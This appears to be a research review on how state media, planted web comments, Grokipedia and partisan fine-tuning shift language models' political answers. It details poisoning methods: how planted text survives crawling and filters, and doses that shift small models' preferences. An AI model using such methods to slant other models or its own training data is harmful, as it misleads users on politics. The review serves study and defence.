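They gave copies of the model continued pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text:

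- Newspaper articles that followed a government script.
- Other articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the first set by broad topic, year and length.
- Ordinary web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, after the researchers had removed pages that resembled state-coordinated media.

Each copy trained on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400 examples. They then gave every version the same post-training on 6,706 example instructions and answers, nearly all in English, so that it could answer questions. The control was the base model with the same post-training but no extra Chinese text.

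Next they asked all the versions 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the base model's and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had no effect, each model would win about half the comparisons. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model won almost 80%. With 144 questions, the 95% margin of error is between six and seven percentage points, so chance can't explain the result. Those examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, whereas pretraining uses trillions.

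Unlike the shift in a lean score, this win rate measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. A model whose answers all became very slightly more favourable could win every comparison. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again produced the largest increase in favourable answers.

The example answers suggest that the changes could be substantial. Asked "Is China an autocracy?", the base model said yes, and so did the copy trained on ordinary web pages. Both copies trained on news said no. The one trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news said that China is a democratic country. But when asked whether local elections are fair, the copy trained on web pages said yes without qualification, while the one trained on unscripted news listed several problems. The win rates are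 better evidence because single answers can mislead.

All three sets of text made answers about China more favourable, so the comparison sets are needed to tell how much of the 80% is due to the scripted articles themselves. The copy trained on ordinary Chinese web pages also had additional training, better Chinese and exposure to the general tone of those pages, but it moved less. The unscripted articles were also news and came from the same period, and they too had a smaller effect. This suggests that the scripted set's larger effect comes from something particular to those articles, most plausibly the way they present the government.

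The topic matching was coarse, with categories as broad as local politics or business and finance. Scripted articles may mention Xi or the party more often than unscripted ones in the same category, so part of the difference may come from the subject rather than the slant. The state also controls the unscripted press, so the gap between the two news sets understates the full effect of media control. A fourth set, of Chinese articles critical of the government, would have made the case for slant as the cause even stronger if it had pushed the answers the other way.

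The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training text, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers about China also shifted, but less, and answers about other countries changed much less. The researchers found the same overall pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Post-training could weaken the effect. Translating the example instructions into Chinese shrank the gap between the trained models and the base model. This matters for commercial models, which get far more post-training than these did, and in many languages. The order of training probably exaggerated the effect. Llama was trained on the state text last, and models tend to be influenced more by recent text than by earlier text, whereas a commercial corpus mixes state text with everything else. The experiment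 therefore shows that scripted news can make answers more favourable, but it can't show how much such news has done so in ChatGPT or Claude.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If state media affects commercial models in this way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. The researchers translated each answer into the other language and showed nine research assistants both answers in one language, so that they couldn't tell which was originally Chinese. The assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

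The researchers then repeated the test with language models as judges. The Chinese answer about China was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, and, among Anthropic's models, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Answers about Russia and North Korea also tended to be more favourable in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

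In the fifth study, the researchers replaced their own questions with 822 real ones from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of the questions mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and the Chinese answers were again more favourable. The researchers estimated that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in the ChatGPT collection were about Chinese politics, and that nearly half of those were requests to write something, such as a school essay.

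### The 37-country audit

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. The study used this threshold because a language such as Spanish is written in many countries with different media systems, while one government influences almost all Turkmen text. Four models answered 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, once in English and once in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, according to an index by Reporters Without Borders, the more likely the answer in its national language was to favour its government more than the English answer did. For countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

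The studies of commercial models are partly correlational. The researchers could change the language of a question, so they can attribute differences in the answers to the language. But they couldn't change how much state media a model was trained on while keeping everything else about that language the same, and they couldn't assign press freedom to countries. Turkmenistan and Norway differ in press freedom, but also in wealth, history, public opinion and the amount of text on the web.

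### Culture, tone and other explanations

Differences in tone between languages are unlikely to explain most of the result. If some languages simply had a warmer or more deferential style, their answers should be warmer about every country. The researchers asked about the United States and China in the 37 languages and generally didn't find the pattern that appeared for the home country, although languages from countries with little press freedom did favour China somewhat.

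Patriotism is harder to rule out. People may write more kindly about their own country than foreigners do, whoever controls the newspapers. But people in free countries are patriotic too, and their languages showed no such advantage. Patriotism could still be stronger, or critics quieter, where the press is less free. State control would often be the cause, since censorship removes critical writing and propaganda influences what citizens write. The audits can't separate what a government has published from what its citizens sincerely believe.

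Another possible explanation is that English-language media are unusually hard on authoritarian governments, which would make any other language look friendly by comparison. But the pattern held when Spanish or Chinese was the baseline instead, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

Post-training may also contribute to the difference between languages. If developers do more of it in English, models may have learned to give careful, balanced answers in English but not in Uzbek. The weaker effect after Chinese post-training in the Llama experiment fits this explanation. It would explain why a slant survives in some languages, but not why the slant favours the local government, so it complements the training-data explanation.

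The researchers also asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive various vaccine doses. The models most often gave the American schedule. Where a country's official timing differed from the American one, GPT-4o was more likely to give the local answer if few people outside that country spoke the language. The estimated rate of local answers was 8% where 60% of speakers lived in the country and almost 17% where 98% did. Because an age in months leaves no room for patriotic tone, this result supports the idea that a national institution can influence answers through text in its own language, though at 17% the influence is modest.

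The researchers acknowledge that no single study is conclusive. The Llama experiment shows that training on state media text can shift a model's views, and the phrase test makes it very likely that commercial models were trained on such text. The audits found the pattern one would expect from these two results. State media probably contributes to that pattern, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

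### Results for current models

The audits used models from 2023 and 2024. In 2026 Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, led a repeat of the main tests on current models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers (relative to English) was −0.89, which means that differences in press freedom statistically account for about 79% of the variation in the scores. This result is open to the same rival explanations as before.

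Every current model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages. The newer models also completed the state phrases far more often than the older ones. Larger models memorise more of their training data, so this increase may not mean that developers now use more state media. The results still suggest that two years of better models and more safety work haven't removed the state media text or its apparent effects.

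### State media from 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, looked for state media from far more governments. They searched FineWeb, a family of open training corpora, for pages from known state outlets' websites and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, so they separated these from outlets whose content a government controls.

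Controlled outlets' share of English-language state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump came mainly from independent state outlets blocking web crawlers. But over the same period, state media as a whole, controlled and independent, fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to about 0.18%. The 93% also depends on labels from 2025, when the classification moved the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America, into the controlled group. With labels from 2022, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

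State media makes up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages, where less other writing competes with it:

| Language | State media's share of pages | Controlled outlets' share of those pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |

A large share of state media doesn't have to mean government control, as the Norwegian figures show. The "controlled" group also includes US broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia, so the Uyghur figure doesn't measure Beijing's share alone.

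Li and colleagues found that state media made up 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, while Waight and colleagues reported 1.64%. The two studies used different corpora and different methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues searched for state media's wording on any site and found most of their matches on other sites. Counting only the outlets' own pages can therefore miss most of the state's text in a language where official wording circulates widely.

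### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to evaluate statements about the war between Russia and Ukraine, using 112 languages. Ten statements took Russia's side and ten took Ukraine's. Each model scored its agreement with every statement ten times in every language. The balance is the average agreement with the Russian side minus the average agreement with the Ukrainian side, and it ranges from −100 to 100.

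The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts: −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, was closest to neutral at −27.3. Chupilkin then matched languages to countries. Countries whose languages produced answers less favourable to Ukraine tended to have populations with a better opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). Among 41 donor countries, those whose answers were less favourable also tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71).

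Russian state media is one possible cause, but the evidence for it is unclear. The score for Russian is only about three points closer to Russia's side than the average country's score of −47.9. Poor language skills could explain part of the pattern, because a model that barely understood the statements would agree about equally with both sides and score close to zero, which looks like sympathy for Russia on this scale. Estonia and Lithuania have some of the most pro-Ukrainian scores, and both have a free press. Text that reflects sincere public opinion could produce such scores without any government directing it. Chupilkin suggests information warfare as a possible explanation but did not trace any narrative through the training data.

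## Slanted text planted on the open web

People without a government's control of the press can only add pages or comments to the web, and most of what they add never enters a model's training data.

### From a web page to a training corpus

First, a crawler has to visit the page and save a copy. Many websites block crawlers. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, which saves roughly two billion pages in each monthly release. Next, extraction software reduces the page to plain text, dropping menus, boilerplate and sometimes readers' comments. Filters then discard pages that look like spam, duplicate other pages, are in the wrong language or score poorly for quality.

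Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in public comments would get past all three obstacles. They posted nothing on real websites. Instead they took pages that Common Crawl had already saved, swapped the existing comments for planted text on their own computers, and ran the pages through the software behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The estimate is a product of three probabilities:

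P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Of every 100,000 crawled pages, 3,400 have comments. About 2,445 of those keep the planted comment after extraction, and about 134 pass the filters. Most of the losses have little to do with the planted text, since only 7.2% of the pages passed the filters even when Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place. The filters apply to whole pages, so a slanted comment beneath an acceptable article usually passes or fails with the article.

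The first factor is probably too high, because it counts every page with comments as one where an outsider could add text, and some sites block automated posts. The estimate also uses Common Crawl as a proxy for large developers' private crawlers, and one set of filters as a proxy for every developer's. Those filters keep only English, so a developer who also wanted other languages would discard fewer pages. Planted text would appear on 0.13% of crawled pages only if someone had added text to every page with comments.

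Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The two figures are hard to compare, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of a finished corpus. The planted texts were also much shorter than a typical encyclopedia article, averaging 37.5 words.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, a modest version of Musk's plan for Grok. To test what this does to planted text, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived on 1.2% of the pages and trigger phrases on 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than its rival survived on 65.3%. GPT-4o mini was told only to paraphrase, and a model told to correct errors might remove more of the claims.

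Developers can also filter for slant directly, though the methods are crude. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model that covers 34 European languages. Tilde removed websites on blocklists of propaganda outlets, but still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian text in the Russian data. So it sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. This probably also removed Russian-language criticism of the war, because sorting by topic doesn't separate opposing views.

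### What planted text did to small models

Planted text that reaches the corpus may still not change the model's answers. To measure its effect, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. In each run it favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers wrote 60 short questions with answers for each pair of companies, using 40 for training and 20 for testing.

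For each test question, the researchers compared the probabilities of two answers, one that preferred the favoured company and the same answer with the names swapped. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the answer preferring the favoured company was more probable, so 50% means no preference. They measured the shift against a clean control of the same size, once after pretraining and again after fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained no planted text.

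| Weights in the model | Shift before post-training, 0.001% dose | Shift before post-training, 0.1% dose | Shift after post-training, 0.001% dose | Shift after post-training, 0.1% dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

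Before post-training, the lowest dose shifted the largest model by 11.2 points, more than half the shift from a hundred times as much planted text. It shifted the smallest model by only 3.0 points. Part of this difference may arise because the largest model was trained on more text. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so a dose of 0.001% was about 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

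Post-training then removed most of the shift. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 40% of it and the largest kept 14%. The post-training examples taught the models how to chat and when to refuse, and the researchers hadn't chosen them to correct views about car makers or vaccines. This suggests that ordinary post-training can weaken a slant the developer doesn't know about.

It may not remove the slant completely. With three pairs of companies and 20 test questions for each, a shift of 2.6 points could be chance. But all fifteen combinations of size and dose still favoured the planted company more than the clean model did, which would be an unlikely accident if the results were independent. (They aren't fully independent, since the three doses at each size share one clean control.)

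Graf and colleagues also changed the format of the test, using the planted text's format for the pretrained models and an assistant's chat format for the post-trained ones. Some of the apparent fading may therefore come from the new format, in which case the preference is still in the weights. The change may matter most for planted text without question and answer labels, the version closest to ordinary prose. With that text, the largest model's shift fell from 18.2 points before post-training to −0.3 after. Testing the post-trained model in the original format would show whether the preference was gone or only absent from chat.

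### Why an earlier experiment found a lasting effect

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) had already shown that planting text in 0.1% of the training data can leave a measurable shift after post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. The planted dialogues favored one side in 50 product comparisons, such as HP versus Epson printers, and gave the wrong answer to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest.

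The post-training had two steps, example answers followed by preference learning. Afterwards the models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One model with 7 billion weights replied that Texas was slightly smaller than California. (The paper's lower figure of 0.001% comes from a different attack, which makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. For preferences, Zhang and colleagues tested only 0.1%.)

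Model size alone doesn't explain the difference from Graf's result, because both teams trained models with about a billion weights. The amount of text on each comparison doesn't explain it either. Zhang and colleagues seem to have divided their 0.1% among all 100 comparisons, which gives each about a million tokens, while Graf's largest model was trained on about 52 million tokens on a single pair of companies.

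The lack of variety in Graf's planted texts is a more likely explanation. The set had only 40 short texts for each pair of companies. If each was about 50 tokens long, the largest model was trained on each one roughly 26,000 times at the highest dose. It may have learned the wording more than a general preference, and the learned wording might not carry over to chat. Zhang's planted dialogues also used the chat formats of five existing assistants, which may have made them more likely to influence the finished assistant.

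The two teams also used different post-training examples, and Graf's newer set may have been more effective. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 comparisons while Graf and colleagues tested three, so Zhang's team could detect a small effect more reliably, and the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues planned to release their models, which would let someone apply Graf's post-training to them and see how much of the shift remains.

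Neither team planted political text. The clean models in Graf's experiment had almost no preference between the companies, with scores between 51% and 57%. A corpus already contains a vast amount of argument about taxes or immigration, so the same quantity of planted text might shift a model's views on those topics less.

### Russia's Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant text on a large scale is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder found that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

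In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network was publishing at least three million articles a year and probably flooding the training data of language models with them. It called this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

That March, NewsGuard researchers tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time. They wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which would mainly mean search results. Meduza (2025) changed this to "training data" in its headline. The distinction matters because a company can block a website from search results at once, whereas text that a model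 has learned stays in its weights. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest, since it launched a service to protect models from foreign influence at the same time as the audit.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) disputes the audit, objecting that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions and that it counted false claims the chatbots had flagged as disinformation together with ones they had repeated. The study put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, for 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, four of them to support a false claim.

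Nearly all the citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's own stories, on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers therefore attributed the citations to data voids, which are subjects where a search finds little except unreliable pages. They reasoned that grooming would have produced citations across many kinds of question.

The study makes a good case that search explains the citations, but it can't show that training had no effect. Planted text should have the most effect on subjects that nobody else writes about, whether a model finds it in a search or learns it in training, so both explanations predict the same pattern. Counting citations can't rule out training either, because a model can repeat something from its training without citing a page.

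Later audits suggest that the choice of questions explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda questions agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, and the rate was lower still for the news questions.

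The Global Disinformation Index chose questions from data voids and found a much higher rate. In its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral did so in about a third.

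One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Mistral's eight answers ranged from saying yes to saying there was no evidence. Russian state media made the claim in July 2026, probably too late for either model to have learned it in training, so search is the likely source. In a separate test, GDI blocked Claude from seeing 191 listed sites. The sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the block and in one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to show whether blocking helps. Riddle, a site that covers Russian affairs, argues that the NewsGuard audit and the data-void study don't contradict each other, because propaganda works best where reliable information is scarce.

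To check whether Pravda's text is reaching training data, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. Its report, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), counts 37 archived pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that this will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

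That claim goes further than the evidence. If each page had about 400 tokens, 40,000 pages would contain 16 million tokens. Even if the filters removed nothing, that would be 0.00016% of a ten-trillion-token corpus, roughly the size SpaceXAI reports for Grok 4.5. The smallest share tested in Graf's experiment was about six times as large, and all of that text concerned one pair of companies, while Pravda's articles cover many subjects. But Pravda's articles may make up most of the available text on a few obscure claims, and the estimate leaves out the network's sites in other languages.

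DFRLab also ran a completion test like the one for Chinese state phrases, giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentences of articles. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model couldn't reproduce text from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. DFRLab couldn't run a useful test on Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer.

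Israel, like Russia, has funded text aimed at chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a fake American think tank, funded by Israel, whose website published a hundred reports in nine days to make chatbots argue for Israel. The reports total more than half a million words, or about 700,000 tokens, which is 0.000007% of a ten-trillion-token training set. Any effect would therefore be much more likely to come through search than through training.

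### Grokipedia as training text

Slanted text can also enter training data through reference works. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reported that Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites. The encyclopedia Grokipedia could have a larger effect because a model made by one company, xAI, writes every article.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supported conservatives and, separately, the probability that its author supported liberals. A biography's lean is the average of the first probability minus the second. In February 2026, 89% of the Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. For Democrats, the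 average difference was 0.001. A second comparison in November, after Grokipedia had apparently rewritten some of its articles, gave almost the same result.

Koch and Posztos then matched 1,022 of the politicians to scores based on their votes in Congress, which run from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The difference between the two encyclopedias roughly followed a line:

Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score.

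For a conservative with a voting score of 0.5, the line shows a shift of 0.18 to the right, and for a liberal at −0.6, a shift of 0.07 to the left. The line crosses zero at about −0.3, so only the more liberal Democrats move left. Lean rises about twice as steeply with the voting score on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates the distance between politicians rather than simply favouring one party, perhaps because the model describes each politician as a supporter would. They found no extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money.

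The classifier can't reliably distinguish taking a side from describing one. Both encyclopedias report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban, and Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate". Those words raise the estimated probability that the author is conservative from almost zero to almost one, though a neutral writer could use the same phrase. Some of the measured stretching may therefore come from longer descriptions of politicians' positions. Koch and Posztos found a similar ratio in the third of pairs closest in length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the stretching.

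*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used a different method and also found Grokipedia less neutral. Four language models rated 1,394 pairs of articles about government members from many countries. They rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased, against 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia to social liberals. All four models, even Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased, though the gap was smallest in Grok's ratings. The percentages depend heavily on the model, since Claude rated only 25% of all the articles as neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%.

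AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to a count that Koch and Posztos quote. Those citations show that chatbots find it in searches. Vlahos and colleagues suggest that future models may also train on it, but there is no public evidence yet that any model has.

If crawlers collect Grokipedia, the usual filters may well let it through. Graf and colleagues note that developers often train their quality filters to favor text that resembles Wikipedia, and Grokipedia imitates that format. A developer who doesn't want it can block its website, which is much easier than finding slanted comments scattered across millions of pages. But, as with Chinese state media, the block wouldn't catch copies on other sites.

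## Fine-tuning on partisan answers and skewed ratings

In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, ordinary post-training removed most of the slant that planted web text had given their models. Someone who can skew the post-training itself needs far less text, and the model then goes through little or no further training that could remove the slant.

### Why a few hundred examples can be enough

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, summed over the tokens of the example reply. This sum, called the loss, falls whenever the model assigns the reply a higher probability, regardless of the views in it.

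Suppose a model argues against tax cuts 90% of the time and for them 10% of the time, and is then fine-tuned on replies that all argue for them. If the choice of side were a single prediction, its loss would start at −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. The model can reduce this loss by arguing for tax cuts more often, without learning any economics, because it learned both arguments in pretraining.

The push from each example is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives to the example's side. This factor falls from 0.9 at the start to 0.1 once the model argues for tax cuts 90% of the time, so the first examples cause most of the shift.

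Fine-tuning can change an answer the model learned from trillions of words of pretraining text, because that text affects the model only through its weights, which fine-tuning changes directly. In pretraining, articles for and against tax cuts push the weights in different directions, while slanted fine-tuning examples all push them the same way. The examples are also in the question-and-answer format that users will later use.

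In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' views changed during post-training. They saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout the process and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 contested topics. When they trained the smallest Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. That share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, instead raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points.

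Neither dataset was designed to teach views on immigration, but the models' views came to reflect the balance of views in their examples. Of the relevant examples that the researchers sampled, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed a model's internal activity in partisan directions. The pretrained version then wrote partisan text, while the post-trained version wrote balanced text under the same push. This suggests that neutral post-training can keep partisan material the model learned earlier out of its answers without removing it from the model. If so, partisan post-training could draw on plenty of material already in the model.

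### A thousand partisan answers

Chen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how far such training can move a model. Starting from Pew Research Center survey questions, they had GPT-4 generate about 6,000 new ones on six topics: guns and crime, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 then wrote two answers to each question, one from the left and one from the right, each under 100 words and without naming the political side.

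The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 of these answers at a time (perhaps 130,000 tokens), all on one topic and from one side. The table shows GPT-3.5's lean scores on five of the topics, calculated from the published shares of left, neutral and right answers. Each model was tested on the topic it was trained on. The last column gives the lean score of the right-leaning training answers.

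| Topic | Before training | After left-leaning answers | After right-leaning answers | Right-leaning training answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and crime | −0.11 | −0.98 | +0.92 | +0.86 |
| Economy | −0.78 | −1.00 | +0.94 | +0.88 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.85 | −0.98 | +0.49 | +0.35 |
| Immigration | −0.29 | −0.99 | +0.87 | +0.87 |
| Race | −0.82 | −0.97 | +0.69 | +0.50 |

On the economy, the model shifted right by 1.72, out of a possible 1.78 from its starting point. The trained models ended up about as far right as their examples, or further. GPT-4's right-leaning answers on gender were so mild that it later labelled almost half of them neutral, and the trained model also moved the least past the centre on that topic.

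These numbers are probably larger than the effect a user would notice, for two reasons. The template for collecting answers included instructions to write from a distinct political perspective (left, right or neutral) and to state a clear position, which discourages hedging. Each topic also had only slightly more than 1,000 questions, so the models had probably seen most of the test questions in training.

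Training on one topic usually also shifted answers on the other five. These results avoid the second problem because the researchers removed training questions that overlapped with the other topics.

The researchers then trained Llama 2 on fewer answers, all about gender, and tested it on the economy, race and immigration. Training on 100 left-leaning answers moved its scores on the economy and race close to −1, and using 500 moved them little further. Training on 100 right-leaning answers also moved both scores well to the right. On immigration, however, 100 left-leaning answers moved the score from near neutral to about −0.7, while 100 right-leaning answers barely changed it.

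In another test, they mixed 1,000 partisan answers with the 52,000 ordinary examples in Alpaca, so about 2% of the data was partisan. The model still shifted substantially. Alpaca alone had already moved it somewhat to the left, so the shift should be measured against a model trained only on Alpaca. Because the number of partisan answers stayed at 1,000, the test shows only that a small share can be enough, not whether fewer answers would be.

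Chen and colleagues also checked their results with the Political Compass Test. By the quiz's own scoring, left-leaning training moved both models towards the libertarian left, and right-leaning training moved them towards the authoritarian right. The researchers also had Claude 3 Sonnet label the answers, which gave these shifts:

| Model | After left-leaning training | After right-leaning training |
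|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.35 to −0.65 | +0.63 to +0.89 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.52 to −0.71 | +0.03 to +0.34 |

The ranges cover the six training topics. GPT-3.5 passes this check easily. The evidence that Llama 2 shifted to the right is much weaker. Right-leaning training on the economy moved it by about 1.5 on the original economic questions but by only 0.11 on the quiz. Because the quiz has only 62 statements, most of Llama 2's rightward shifts on it could be due to chance.

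The paper also concludes that larger models are easier to manipulate, but GPT-3.5 differs from Llama 2 in much more than size. In the best-controlled comparison, between two sizes of Llama 2 with the same pretraining data, the larger model generally shifted less, partly because it began further left.

Both main models are long superseded, but later work has confirmed the basic result. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) shifted GPT-4.1's views by fine-tuning it on 50 to 200 examples, and the slant spread from the innocuous-looking subjects of those examples to unrelated ones.

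Slanted articles can have a related effect on newer models. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen 3 on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions of the same 52,304 articles. In simulated debates, language models normally accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than those from right-leaning users, but training on Grokipedia reversed this. The test measured how readily the model accepts other people's arguments, not what position it states itself.

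### Finer positions, and prompting as an alternative

Left and right are coarse categories, so Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, tried to train models towards five American political positions: progressive left, left wing, centre, right wing and conservative right. They collected statements by 447 politicians and sorted the politicians into the five groups by the bills they had co-sponsored. GPT-4o turned the statements into about 21,800 questions and answers. The researchers then fine-tuned three small open models (Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) on these and some smaller sets of political exercises.

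They also tried telling the original models which ideology to adopt. On the Political Compass Test, whose axes run from −10 to 10, models told to be progressive scored 2.4 points to the left of those told to be centrist. Fine-tuning the models instead, without naming the ideology in the prompt, produced a gap of 7.4 points. Doing both made little further difference.

Fine-tuning mostly failed to separate groups on the same side of the political spectrum. The progressive models scored only 1.0 point to the left of the left-wing ones, and the two right-wing groups were 1.9 points apart. Neither difference was statistically significant.

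In a more practical test, the researchers had the models choose whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills in Congress, then scored them as if they were politicians. A model matched its group if its score was within one standard deviation of the real members' average. Prompted and fine-tuned models each matched in 7 of 15 cases. The fine-tuned models missed by less on average (1.0 standard deviations instead of 1.3), but Paschalides and colleagues overstate the result when they write that fine-tuning consistently did better.

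Prompts can have large effects in other settings. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports how much ten models' answers changed when a question used one side's wording instead of the other's. Contested terms alone moved the answers by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and slanted premises moved them by 1.14. The larger figure is 28% of the scale's range, whereas right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 across 86% of its range on the economy. (The studies used different models and scales, so this is only a rough comparison.)

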